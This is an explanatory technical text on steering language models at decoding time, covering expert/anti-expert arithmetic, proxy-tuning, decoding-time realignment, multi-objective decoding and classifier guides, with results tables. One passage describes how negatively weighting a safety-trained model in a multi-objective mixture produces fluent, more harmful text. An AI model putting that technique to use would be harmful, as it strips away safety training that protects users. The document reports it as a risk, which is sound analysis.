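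For sentiment, the expert was trained on about 4,000 positive film reviews and the anti-expert on about as many negative ones. On neutral prompts, α = 3.2 raised the share of positive continuations from 50% to 94%. On prompts that GPT-2 had continued only negatively, 36% of the continuations became positive. Reversing the sign of α makes the same pair steer towards negative text, which was easier. On prompts that GPT-2 almost always continued positively, the positive share fell from 99% to 36%.

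The positive expert alone did better on the negative prompts, at 44%, but it tended to turn every text towards films. Its perplexity was 64, compared with 46 for the steered model and 29 for GPT-2 without steering. Liu and colleagues chose a steering strength of 3.2 because above that value, each further gain in sentiment reduced fluency by more.

### Subtracting a weak model from a strong one

DExperts requires fine-tuning for each property, but contrastive decoding needs none because its anti-expert is a weaker model. Small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more than large ones, so subtracting a small model should reduce these faults in the large one. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the large model gives considerable probability to repeating "Hawaii" or "Honolulu" and only 0.1 to the correct continuation, "1961". The small model gives "1961" a much lower probability, so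 "1961" ranks first after the subtraction.

Li and colleagues rank the tokens that pass the cut-off by the ratio alone, without a separate base model, and use beam search to find a text with a high total score. They paired GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) with GPT-2 small (100 million), and OPT-13B with OPT-125M, and used each pair to continue news, Wikipedia articles and stories. Human raters judged the results more coherent than text from top-p sampling 2.6 times as often as the reverse, and more fluent 1.4 times as often.

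How well the method works depends on the choice of weak model. It worked best when the two models came from the same family and differed most in size. If the models are identical, their predictions cancel completely and the text becomes repetitive. Subtracting a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, helped less because its errors are too unlike the large model's. In summarization, the method did worse than ordinary beam search. Li and colleagues attribute this to the small model's most likely summaries already being good, so that subtracting them removes useful text.

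O'Brien and Lewis (2023) applied contrastive decoding to problem solving in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They kept the strong model's own logits in the sum, so the strong model served as both base and expert. With LLaMA-65B as the strong model and a 1.5-billion-parameter LLaMA as the weak one, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 51.0% without steering to 57.7% at α = 0.25. It was 56.8% at α = 0.5 and 44.6% at α = 1. A 7-billion-parameter weak model lowered accuracy. The 1.5-billion-parameter model added about 3% to the computation.

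The gain seems to come from better planning of the solution, since calculation got slightly worse. O'Brien and Lewis sorted the errors on 100 problems by hand. With contrastive decoding, missing steps fell from 22 to 20 and misunderstandings from 24 to 21, but arithmetic errors rose from 4 to 8. These differences are too small to prove much by themselves, but the model also did slightly worse on a separate test of arithmetic alone. Contrastive decoding gave no consistent gain when the model had to answer without writing out its reasoning.

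Factual recall also declined, from 72.2% to 69.9% on TriviaQA. This goes against the hope that subtracting a weak model would bring out facts only the strong model has learned. Both models may have learned many of the tested facts, in which case the subtraction also lowers the scores of correct answers.

### Proxy-tuning: a small pair in place of a large training run

Suppose a developer has a large pretrained base model and cannot afford to tune it, or has no access to its weights. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, tune a small model instead and add the resulting change in its logits to the large model's. The tuned small model is the expert, and the same model before tuning is the anti-expert. With α = 1, the sum is

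$$z_{\text{large}} + \bigl(z_{\text{small, tuned}} - z_{\text{small}}\bigr) = z_{\text{small, tuned}} + \bigl(z_{\text{large}} - z_{\text{small}}\bigr)$$

The left side can be read as a large model plus the effect of tuning, and the right side as a small tuned model plus the benefit of larger pretraining, though the sum is the same. The second reading suggests comparing the steered system with the small tuned model, which is a stricter test than comparing it with the untuned large model. The steered system should beat the small tuned model because it takes far more compute to run.

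Liu and colleagues steered the pretrained Llama-2-70B with the difference between Llama-2-7B-Chat and the pretrained Llama-2-7B. The chat model has gone through instruction tuning and preference training. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Tuned 7B alone | Pretrained 70B | Steered 70B | Tuned 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions, win rate | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| GSM8K | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
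| Toxic output (lower is better) | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Misleading questions, multiple choice | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| Misleading questions, open answers | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

Liu and colleagues report that steering closes 88% of the gap between the pretrained and the tuned 70B models, averaged over the five tests, but the tuned 7B model alone closes about 76%, calculated in the same way from the table. The effect of steering also varied widely between tests. It closed only 53% of the gap on GSM8K but over 100% on the open answers, where the steered model was more truthful than the tuned 70B model.

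Steering gave weaker results on programming, where the steered 13B and 70B models beat their expert, a 7B model specialised in Python, in only one of four comparisons. Liu and colleagues suggest that a larger model's general pretraining adds little once the small model has specialised. The larger model helped much more on trivia, where a 7B model fine-tuned for TriviaQA scored 55.8%, the steered 70B model 62.7% and a directly tuned 70B model 63.1%.

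In a similar experiment with GSM8K, the training solutions put the final answer after four hash signs. Only the small expert was trained on this format, but more than 99% of the steered models' solutions used it. Steering can therefore make a very unlikely token the most likely one. Liu and colleagues' formula has no plausibility cut-off, and a cut-off at a tenth of the top probability could have blocked this kind of change.

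On misleading questions, truthfulness kept rising as the steering strength α increased from 0.2 to 2, but informativeness peaked at 0.4, possibly because stronger steering makes the model decline to answer more often.

Liu and colleagues also steered GPT-3.5, whose weights are private. They trained Llama-2-7B further on news articles and used the change in its predictions to update GPT-3.5's answers to multiple-choice questions about recent events. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%, although the further-trained Llama model reached only 37.2% alone. The test was favourable because they had retrieved the articles by searching for the test questions.

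### Results from 2025 and 2026

The pair no longer has to come from the base model's family. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) steered the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B with the difference between OLMo2-1B-Instruct and OLMo2-1B. Because the Llama and OLMo2 vocabularies differ, all three models were first converted to predict bytes. On GSM8K, Llama scored 55.3% alone, OLMo2-1B-Instruct scored 51.9%, and the steered Llama scored 76.6%. On MMLU, the scores were 27.8%, 35.2% and 59.5%, respectively.

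The large model's 27.8% on MMLU is close to guessing among four options, so much of the gain probably comes from answering in the right form, which lets the score reflect knowledge from pretraining. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares responses to open-ended instructions, the steered model and the small expert tied at 33.5%. The large model apparently contributed knowledge and reasoning but did not measurably improve open-ended responses.

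Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, use the same arithmetic to suppress facts. An analyst who tests a forecasting method on past data needs a model that does not already contain the outcome, but retraining a large model without recent data is too expensive. Merchant and Levy instead train one small model on the material to be forgotten and another on material to be retained. Their method, divergence decoding, adds the second model's logits to the large model's and subtracts the first's. A variant bans the k tokens that score highest in the first model relative to the second, and leaves the large model's other logits unchanged.

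They steered Gemma-3-27B with two fine-tuned 4B models. For the test, they picked 41 company takeovers that the large model could reliably recall and the small one could not, and split them into two sets. They then asked the steered model which companies a given buyer might consider acquiring in the coming year. Both versions of the method significantly reduced how often it named the real targets. General ability hardly changed. The MMLU score fell from 77.9% to 77.6% with α = 2, and to 75.1% when the program banned 250 tokens at each step.

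Xie, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls*, provide a less favourable test of proxy-tuning, using four pairs of models on 11 tasks in classification, question answering and inference. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The two models in the third row are the same size but are successive versions.

| Large model (small model) | Large, untuned | Large, steered | Small, fully fine-tuned | Large, fully fine-tuned |
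|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B (7B) | 55.9 | 84.9 | 85.3 | 88.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B (14B) | 79.3 | 87.5 | 90.8 | 94.1 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 (v0.1) | 77.2 | 81.9 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| Qwen3-14B (8B) | 84.9 | 84.0 | 90.8 | 92.6 |

Steering greatly improved the weakest untuned model but didn't help the strongest. With Qwen3-14B, accuracy rose on five tasks, fell on five and stayed the same on one. In all four rows, the fully fine-tuned small model did better by itself than the steered large one. A developer with these models and tasks would have gotten better results by fine-tuning the small model and using it alone.

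The Qwen3 result on CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, is particularly odd. The steered model scored 69.3%, far below the untuned 14B model (84.9%), the untuned 8B model (83.2%) and the fully fine-tuned 8B model (85.0%).

The formula can produce a wrong answer even when all three models favour the correct one. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the odds in favour of the correct one are 20 to 1 under the base model, 8 to 1 under the expert and 400 to 1 under the anti-expert. The combined odds are 20 × 8 / 400, or 0.4 to 1, so the system picks the wrong answer. Tuning made the small model less confident without changing its answer, and the formula lowers the base model's odds by the same factor. A plausibility cut-off would prevent this error, since the wrong answer has less than a tenth of the correct one's probability under the base model. Xie and colleagues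 don't analyse the drop on CoLA, so it is unclear whether such cases explain it.

Consistent proxy tuning removes most of the problem by computing the expert's training error from the combined logits, so the expert learns the correction that this particular large model needs. In ordinary proxy-tuning, the small expert model learns to answer correctly by itself and is combined with the large model only afterwards. Xie and colleagues found that consistent proxy tuning raised Qwen3-14B's average from 84.0% to 91.8%, but it requires querying the large model for every training example. They then replaced most of those queries with a statistical estimate of the large model's logits and reached 92.1% with 1.6% of the queries.

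### Does tuning shift large and small models alike?

Proxy-tuning works perfectly if tuning would change the large model's logits by exactly as much as it changes the small model's, apart from a constant shared by all tokens. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, derive the same formula from preference training. Suppose training finds the best trade-off between a reward r and a KL penalty of strength β that keeps the model close to its starting point. The tuned model's probability for a whole text y is then

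$$\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

At the optimum, tuning changes a text's log-probability by r/β, minus a constant for the prompt. The term r/β doesn't depend on the size of the model. So if a small and a large model both reached the optimum for the same reward and β, tuning would shift their log-probabilities for whole texts equally, apart from that constant. In practice, training doesn't reach the optimum, and the program only approximates the shift by applying it one token at a time.

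The derivation can't show that the assumption holds for a real pair of models. Any tuned model is optimal for the reward defined by its own log ratio, but a large model might learn a different reward than a small one from the same data. For example, the large model could learn to check its working, while the small one learns only to lay it out neatly.

Mitchell and colleagues tested what each stage of training contributes by combining pretraining at one model size with fine-tuning at another in the Llama-1, Llama-2 and Falcon families. They used GPT-4 to judge the responses to everyday requests and factual questions. Pretraining at a larger size mostly improved factual accuracy, and fine-tuning at a larger size mostly improved helpfulness. Adding the difference between a small tuned model and its base to a large base model closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small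 and large tuned models.

So the assumption is most plausible for changes that a small model can learn as well as a large one, such as answering the question, using a required format or declining a harmful request. The proxy-tuning experiments fit this. Liu and colleagues found that the tokens steering boosted most included those in phrases such as "There is no scientific" and "is a common myth". In worked arithmetic, steering raised the chosen tokens' probability by 0.13 on the left of the equals sign, where the model sets up the calculation, and by 0.06 on the right, where it gives the result.

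The assumption that a small pair's shift suits a larger model is less plausible when tuning teaches the large model something a small one can't learn. Llama-2-70B scored 51.8% on GSM8K after direct tuning, but only 32.0% with the shift from the 7B pair. The assumption is also doubtful when the base model has already learned most of what the pair would add, as Qwen3-14B's high scores before steering suggest it had.

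Even a suitable pair of small models can fail because of formatting. Merchant and Levy describe a list in which the large model is about to write a company's name after "1." If one of the small models expects a stock ticker there, the difference between the two reflects the format instead of what they have learned about the company. Merchant and Levy reduced this problem by fine-tuning both small models on questions and answers that the large model had written.

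If the small pair is wrong about a fact, the outcome depends on where the error came from. In an example from Mitchell and colleagues, a user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small pretrained model gives high probability to his year of birth and to two cities. The small tuned model ranks a place first, but it is the wrong one. The steered large model still names the right city.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose the small pretrained model gives the year a probability of 0.5, the wrong city 0.3 and the right city 0.2. Tuning almost eliminates the year and doubles both cities, to 0.6 and 0.4. Both small models prefer the wrong city to the right one, but this shared error cancels because the ratio of tuned to pretrained probability is 2 for both cities. If the large pretrained model gives the year 0.55, the right city 0.4 and the wrong city 0.05, the steered model picks the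 right city 89% of the time.

Subtracting the untuned model does not cancel an error that tuning introduces. If tuning had moved the small model to 0.9 on the wrong city and 0.1 on the right one, the ratios would be 3 and 0.5. The steered model would name the right city only 57% of the time at α = 1 and 18% at α = 2. The GPT-3.5 and takeover experiments rely on this effect. Both deliberately fine-tuned a small model on facts that changed the large model's answers.

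A plausibility cut-off at a tenth of the highest probability would narrowly exclude the wrong city here, because its probability is 0.05 and a tenth of the year's 0.55 is 0.055. If the large model had given the wrong city 0.1, that city would have passed the cut-off, and even at α = 1 the steered model would have produced it more often than the right one.

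## Changing the strength and balance of preference training at decoding time

Proxy-tuning carries the effect of training from a small model to a large one. A developer can also use the optimum that justifies it to adjust the effect of preference training after the training has finished. The developer can change how strongly one model's training applies or, with several models trained for different goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness, how much each goal counts.

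Preference training looks for the distribution π over responses that maximises the average reward minus the KL penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

A small penalty β lets the model exploit the reward model's errors, while a large one keeps it from learning much. Developers usually choose β by training several models with different values, which takes a lot of compute for large models.

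### Why two models give a whole range of strengths

One line of algebra proves the optimum behind proxy-tuning. Leaving out the prompt x for brevity, it is π*(y) = π<sub>ref</sub>(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}} = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

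As with the product rule, the term with Z does not depend on π, so the maximum is at π = π*.

Now suppose the developer wants the model that a penalty of β/λ would have produced. Its probabilities are proportional to π<sub>ref</sub>(y) exp(λr(y)/β). The model already trained with β reveals the exponential, because exp(r(y)/β) equals Z times π<sub>β</sub>(y)/π<sub>ref</sub>(y). Substituting this gives

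$$\pi_{\beta/\lambda}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \left(\frac{\pi_\beta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\lambda} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1-\lambda}\; \pi_\beta(y)^{\lambda}$$

The reward no longer appears in the formula, so the developer needs only the reference model and one aligned model, meaning one that has gone through preference training. λ = 0 gives the reference model and λ = 1 gives the aligned model. Values between 0 and 1 correspond to a stronger penalty than the one used in training, and values above 1 to a weaker one.

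Suppose the ticket office's model can send three replies about the refund. The reward model gives 0 to a bare "£51", 1 to a polite letter with the amount, and 1.5 to a gushing apology that forgets the amount. With β = 1, the probabilities are:

| Reply | λ = 0 (reference) | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 (aligned) | λ = 2 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare amount | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Polite letter with amount | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
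| Apology without amount | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.63 |

Doubling the strength of the training helps here because it makes the polite letter more likely. At λ = 5, however, the reward model's mistake outweighs that benefit, and most customers never learn what their refund is.

### Decoding-time realignment

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, apply this formula one token at a time. At each step their method, DeRa, computes

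$$z(v) = (1-\lambda)\, z_{\text{ref}}(v) + \lambda\, z_{\text{aligned}}(v)$$

and applies softmax. This is the expert and anti-expert formula with the reference model as both base and anti-expert, and λ as the steering strength.

The formula is exact for whole responses if training reached the optimum. Applying it to single tokens is an approximation, because rescaling at every token generally gives whole responses different probabilities from rescaling once at the end. The token-level rule is still exact at λ = 0 and λ = 1, where it returns one of the two models.

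Liu and colleagues compared DeRa with models retrained at the corresponding penalties. In one test, the reward favoured summaries of 40 to 50 tokens. As λ varied, DeRa and the retrained models earned similar rewards and produced similar spreads of lengths. In both cases, summary quality fell as the length reward rose.

A more realistic test used summaries of Reddit posts and a reward model trained on human comparisons. Liu and colleagues trained T5-Large with β = 0.1, then varied λ from 0.5 to 10, which corresponds to penalties from 0.2 down to 0.01. PaLM 2 judged summaries of 1,000 posts. The DeRa results suggested that a weaker penalty would beat the original, and retraining confirmed it. DeRa's win rates stayed close to those of the retrained models even above λ = 1. DeRa did less well on a second measure, which counts how often a model assigns the human-preferred summary of a pair a higher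 average log-probability per token. Here the gap between DeRa and retraining widened as λ grew.

Extrapolation also damaged the text in other tests. Liu and colleagues asked a model to rewrite lists of arguments as prose without adding claims. It invented claims at λ = 0.011 and did the task properly at λ = 2, but at λ = 5 it copied the arguments word for word and inserted stray characters. A chat model asked how to make a fake credit card gave instructions at λ = 0 and advised against it at λ = 1. At λ = 10 it still warned the user, but ran words together. These are single examples, and a safe upper limit for λ probably varies with the model and the task.

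DeRa can also help detect when preference training has gone too far. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10, the chat model Zephyr-7b scored about as well at λ = 0.5 as at λ = 1. Liu and colleagues therefore retrained it with twice the penalty. The retrained model scored 7.23 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.37 for the original, and recovered most of the mathematical ability lost in preference training. The table gives scores in per cent.

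| Version of Zephyr-7b | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 36.5 | 43.6 | 59.8 |
| Aligned, β = 0.1 | 12.7 | 57.5 | 59.2 |
| Retrained, β = 0.2 | 30.0 | 54.7 | 61.6 |

The last row is for the retrained model, so it supports using DeRa to choose a penalty rather than to run the final system. Running DeRa doubles the time and memory for every token. Averaging the two models' weights avoids this overhead but scored lower on MT-Bench.

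*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) avoids the extra computation by training a single model to imitate the mixture. This cut the number of tokens used by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which writes long chains of reasoning, by 54.6% without lowering performance. DeepScaleR-1.5B, a further-trained version of the same model, uses 33.9% fewer tokens. *DeRaDiff* (2026) applies the formula to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, and finds that values of λ between 0 and 1 are the most stable and perform best.

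### Balancing several goals

Suppose a developer has trained one model for each of several rewards R<sub>i</sub>, and a user wants the weighted reward Σ w<sub>i</sub>R<sub>i</sub>, with weights that sum to one. If all the models started from the same reference and used the same β, the optimum for the weighted reward is

$$\pi_w(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i R_i(y)\Big) \;\propto\; \prod_i \pi_i(y)^{w_i}$$

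The reference model cancels out because its powers add up to one, leaving the ordinary product rule. In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) apply this product to each next-token distribution and take the most probable token, a method they call multi-objective decoding (MOD). Three training runs then cover every weighting of three rewards, whereas retraining would need a new run for each weighting.

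For example, a customer asks the ticket office how the barcodes on its tickets work. The possible replies are a full technical answer that would also help a forger, a general explanation, and a refusal. A model trained for helpfulness gives these replies probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, and one trained for harmlessness gives them 0.05, 0.45 and 0.50. When the two models are weighted equally, the general explanation is the most likely reply, with a probability of 0.54. When the helpfulness model has a weight of 0.9, the technical answer is the most likely, with 0.53 compared with 0.40 for the general explanation.

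Shi and colleagues tested MOD on Llama-2-7B, with separate models trained for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. They compared it with rewarded soups, which averages the models' parameters using the same weights. Each table cell under a method's name lists the scores for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour from automatic reward models. The weighted totals combine the three scores using the weights in the first column. The last column, calculated from Shi and colleagues' results, gives the highest total that any of the three models reaches alone.

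| Weights | MOD | Soups | MOD total | Soups total | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | −0.40, 1.16, 0.67 | −0.11, 0.86, 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.23, 0.48, 0.32 | 0.56, 0.21, 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.99, −0.26, 0.36 | 1.34, −0.55, 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Equal | 0.15, 0.50, 0.67 | 0.49, 0.22, 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.66 |

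The first three rows show that the weights control MOD's balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. Moving weight from harmlessness to helpfulness raises its helpfulness score from −0.40 to 0.99 and lowers its harmlessness score from 1.16 to −0.26.

The evidence that MOD beats soups is weaker. Shi and colleagues highlight a 12.8% improvement, which is the difference between 0.44 and 0.39 in the last row. Across the ten mixed weightings they tested, MOD had the higher total in seven and soups in three. In all ten, MOD scored higher on harmlessness and humour, while soups scored higher on helpfulness. Much of the difference therefore arises because the same weights put the two methods at different points on the trade-off curve. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, soups reach a helpfulness of 0.56 and a harmlessness of 0.21. Interpolating linearly between MOD's second and third rows gives a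 harmlessness of 0.16 at the same helpfulness, so the two curves nearly coincide there. When Shi and colleagues combined only two models at a time, MOD had the better curve for every pair, though for harmlessness and humour it did worse than models retrained on the combined reward.

More surprisingly, the best single model has a higher total than either method at all ten weightings. This is consistent with the derivation, because the product maximises the reward minus the KL penalty, and a model trained hard for one reward may have moved further from the reference. Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid (2026), in *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition*, found a related effect with helpfulness and harmlessness. When they corrected the token-level approximation, which brought the output closer to the exact product, the weighted reward fell at two of three weightings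 and did not clearly change at the third. MOD's advantage is balance. With equal weights, all three of its scores are positive, while each single model scores below zero on at least one.

MOD does have a theoretical advantage over soups. Shi and colleagues prove that for some rewards, no average of the models' parameters gives the optimal model for the combined reward. They also flipped the signs of two parameter matrices in each of the last two attention layers of one model, and soups then fell clearly behind MOD. An attention layer, which lets a model relate the tokens of a prefix to one another, uses these two matrices only through their product, so flipping both leaves its output unchanged. MOD is unaffected because it uses only outputs, but averaging a flipped matrix with an unflipped one cancels much of both.

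The methods differ more when a weight is negative. Shi and colleagues gave a helpfulness model a weight of 5 and a safety model a weight of −4. Soups repeated a single word, while MOD produced fluent text that was much more harmful, with a harmlessness score of −14.9 compared with −8.3 for the helpfulness model alone. This creates a risk, because anyone who can combine a safety-trained model's outputs with another model's can give the safety-trained model a negative weight to produce more harmful text.

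However, MOD does not always produce fluent text. *EMORL* (2025) tested the same logit combination as an alternative to its own method, which combines the models' internal activity. The logit combination reached a total reward of at most 0.59 and a fluency score of only 0.16.

### How closely the mixture matches real training

Reward scores alone do not show whether a mixture of single-reward models behaves like a model trained on the combined reward. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) trained such models and compared them with mixtures, mostly starting from Qwen3-0.6B. For mathematics, it combined rewards for correct answers and response length. The mixture's accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of the trained model's, and its average response length was within 15 tokens. The best single-reward model differed from the trained model by as much as 10 percentage points or 88 tokens.

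With learned reward models, the mixtures achieved between 0.78 and 1.08 of the reward gain from actual training. With simple programmed rewards, such as vocabulary diversity, the mixtures were too weak at first. The training method used by Hamidieh and colleagues discards the scale of the reward, so a model trained on a combined reward moves about as far from the reference model as one trained on a single reward. In the mixture, however, the changes learned by different models partly cancel. Multiplying the combined change by a factor above 1, which plays the same role as λ in DeRa, raised the mixtures' share of the gain to between 0.83 and 1.00.

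The mixture sometimes reached a reward similar to the trained model's but with a different distribution. When the models had learned by reinforcement learning from their own responses, the mixture was closer in KL divergence to the trained model than the reference model was for all 32 combinations of programmed rewards. With direct preference optimisation, which learns from a fixed set of compared responses, it was closer for only 13.

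Hamidieh and colleagues also predicted the effect of training on a new reward that was not a combination of the old ones. They scored a small set of responses with the new reward, then fitted the weights so that the existing models' weighted changes in log-probability reproduced those scores. The quality of the fit on held-out responses indicates whether to trust the prediction. A prediction failed if it achieved less than half of the reward gain and was no closer to the trained model than the reference model was. This happened with 3 of the 23 predictions with a good fit and 15 of the 27 with a poor fit. The models were small, so the results may not carry over to larger models or longer training.

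### Models trained from different references

The derivation of MOD requires a shared reference and a shared β. If each model has its own, the product becomes

$$\prod_i \pi_i(y)^{w_i} \;\propto\; \prod_i \pi_{\text{ref},i}(y)^{w_i}\; \exp\!\Big(\sum_i \frac{w_i}{\beta_i} R_i(y)\Big)$$

Unequal penalties distort the balance between the rewards. A model trained with β = 0.1 counts twice as much as one trained with β = 0.2 when the user gives them equal weights. A developer who knows both values can correct for this by adjusting the weights.

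The problem is harder when the models have different reference models, because the weights then change the starting point as well as the balance of rewards. Suppose neither reward distinguishes between answers X and Y, but the first model's reference prefers X by 9 to 1 and the second's prefers Y by 4 to 1. With a weight of 0.2 on the first model and 0.8 on the second, the product prefers Y by about 2 to 1. With the weights swapped, it prefers X by about 4.4 to 1. A user who adjusts the weights to trade helpfulness against harmlessness, for example, can therefore also reverse an unrelated preference between X and Y.

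The product is still optimal, but for a different objective, which has a weighted KL penalty towards every reference. By the same identity used to show that the product rule is optimal, these penalties are equivalent to a single penalty towards the product of the references. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves the corresponding result for the KL divergence in the opposite direction, where the average of the references replaces their product. Neither result guarantees that the combined reference is a good model.

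Shi and colleagues' largest experiment combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter chat models, which cannot all have shared a reference model. The results depended heavily on the weights. With weights of 0.75, 0.1 and 0.15, the mixture solved 45.1% of programming problems, compared with 41.7% for the coding model alone, and also beat the coding model on mathematics and reasoning. With nearly equal weights, the mixture solved only 22.0% of programming problems, fewer than any of the three models alone.

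If the original references are available, the program can pair each model with its own reference as the anti-expert and use all the pairs to steer one chosen base model. This removes the references' preferences from the mixture but requires running the references too. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) avoids the problem during training by training the reward-specific models together and using their current mixture as the reference for all of them at each round.

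## Steering with a classifier or a reward model

The methods so far steer a language model with the token probabilities of other language models. A classifier or a reward model can also act as the guide, even if it can't generate text. It scores candidate continuations, and the program uses the scores to adjust the base model's distribution.

Suppose the ticket office wants only courteous replies. Let s be the prefix, v a candidate for the next token, and a the event that the finished reply is courteous. The probability that v comes next and the reply turns out courteous has two equivalent forms:

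$$P(v \mid s)\,P(a \mid s, v) = P(a \mid s)\,P(v \mid s, a)$$

P(a | s) is the same for every candidate token, so dividing by it gives

$$P(v \mid s, a) \;\propto\; P(v \mid s)\,P(a \mid s, v)$$

This is Bayes' rule. The base model supplies the first factor on the right, and the guide supplies the second, the probability that the reply will end up courteous if v comes next.

In the example below, a customer has asked for a refund after the deadline, and the base model is about to write the first word of its reply.

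| | "No" | "Sorry" | "Thank" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Guide: chance of a courteous reply | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Product | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Result | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Result with the guide's factor squared | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

The most likely token was "No" under the base model and is now "Sorry". "Thank" has the guide's highest score but still comes last because the base model rarely starts with it. Squaring the guide's factor strengthens the steering enough for "Thank" to overtake "No".

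The three products add up to 0.42, which is the chance that the base model alone would write a courteous reply. If the guide's probabilities were exact, applying the rule at every token would give the same distribution of replies as sampling from the base model repeatedly and keeping only the courteous ones. Repeated sampling takes about 2.4 attempts on average per courteous reply here, but it could take thousands for a rare attribute.

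A reward model returns a score r, which need not be a probability. The program adds wr to the token's logit, which multiplies the token's probability by e<sup>wr</sup> before renormalization. With w = 1 and r = log P(a | s, v), this is Bayes' rule again.

### Three early guides

In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) steered a GPT-2 model of 345 million parameters with classifiers of about 1,000 parameters each, though the steering was slow. Their method, PPLM, changes the base model's stored results for the prefix rather than scoring candidate tokens one by one. The classifier takes the base model's internal activity as input, and a backward pass calculates which changes would make the desired attribute more likely. The base model then computes its next-token distribution from the changed results.

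PPLM makes 3 to 10 such changes for each token. Without constraints, these changes soon produce unrealistic text that the classifier still scores highly. Dathathri and colleagues therefore add a KL penalty and combine the new distribution with the original using the product rule, giving the new distribution a weight of 0.8 to 0.95.

Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, avoided the backward passes. An ordinary classifier has to process each candidate separately, so covering a typical vocabulary takes more than 20,000 runs. GeDi instead uses a small language model that has learned to write two kinds of text, such as positive and negative film reviews, depending on a label. The program runs it once with each label, and each run gives probabilities for the whole vocabulary. If the two kinds are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

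$$P(\text{positive} \mid s, v) = \frac{P^{+}(s, v)}{P^{+}(s, v) + P^{-}(s, v)}$$

where P<sup>+</sup> and P<sup>−</sup> are the probabilities of the text up to and including v under the two labels. As in the expert and anti-expert formula, anything the two labels have in common cancels, including the vocabulary of film reviews. But this factor cannot exceed 1. If the text is 1,000 times as likely under the positive label with one token and 10 times as likely with another, the factors are 0.999 and 0.91. The expert and anti-expert formula would favour the first token by 100 to 1.

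GPT-2 XL alone took 0.060 seconds per token, 0.095 with GeDi and 3.116 with PPLM. Krause and colleagues also raised the factor to a power above 1 and divided the log-probabilities by text length, which made the steering more robust across different lengths.

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, trained a classifier to estimate P(a | s, v) directly. They gave every prefix of each training text the label of the full text, so the classifier learns to predict whether the finished text will have the attribute, even if the prefix shows no sign of it yet. At each decoding step, the classifier scores the base model's 200 most likely next tokens.

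Yang and Klein tested FUDGE on the closing couplets of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. Given the first line, the program had to write a second line that rhymed, kept the metre and ended a sentence. They used one classifier for each requirement and added the log-probabilities, which is correct if the requirements are independent given the text. Neither GPT-2 Medium alone nor PPLM ever succeeded. A fine-tuned GPT-2 succeeded 21% of the time and FUDGE 44%, although perplexity rose from 44 to 71. In one couplet, the tenth syllable had to rhyme with "fear". "Clear" would have fitted after seven syllables, but FUDGE wrote "pretty" first, which made "clear" the tenth.

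GeDi did poorly in a recent test on newer models. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to steer the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B towards one of three reading levels or one of three degrees of politeness, with GPT-4o judging the results. GeDi hit the target 39% of the time for reading level and 22% for politeness. An and colleagues' own method, which needs no neural guide, reached 85% and 77%. It counts which tokens are unusually common in texts of the desired kind, then adds a fixed bonus to the highest-scoring of these among the base model's likely tokens.

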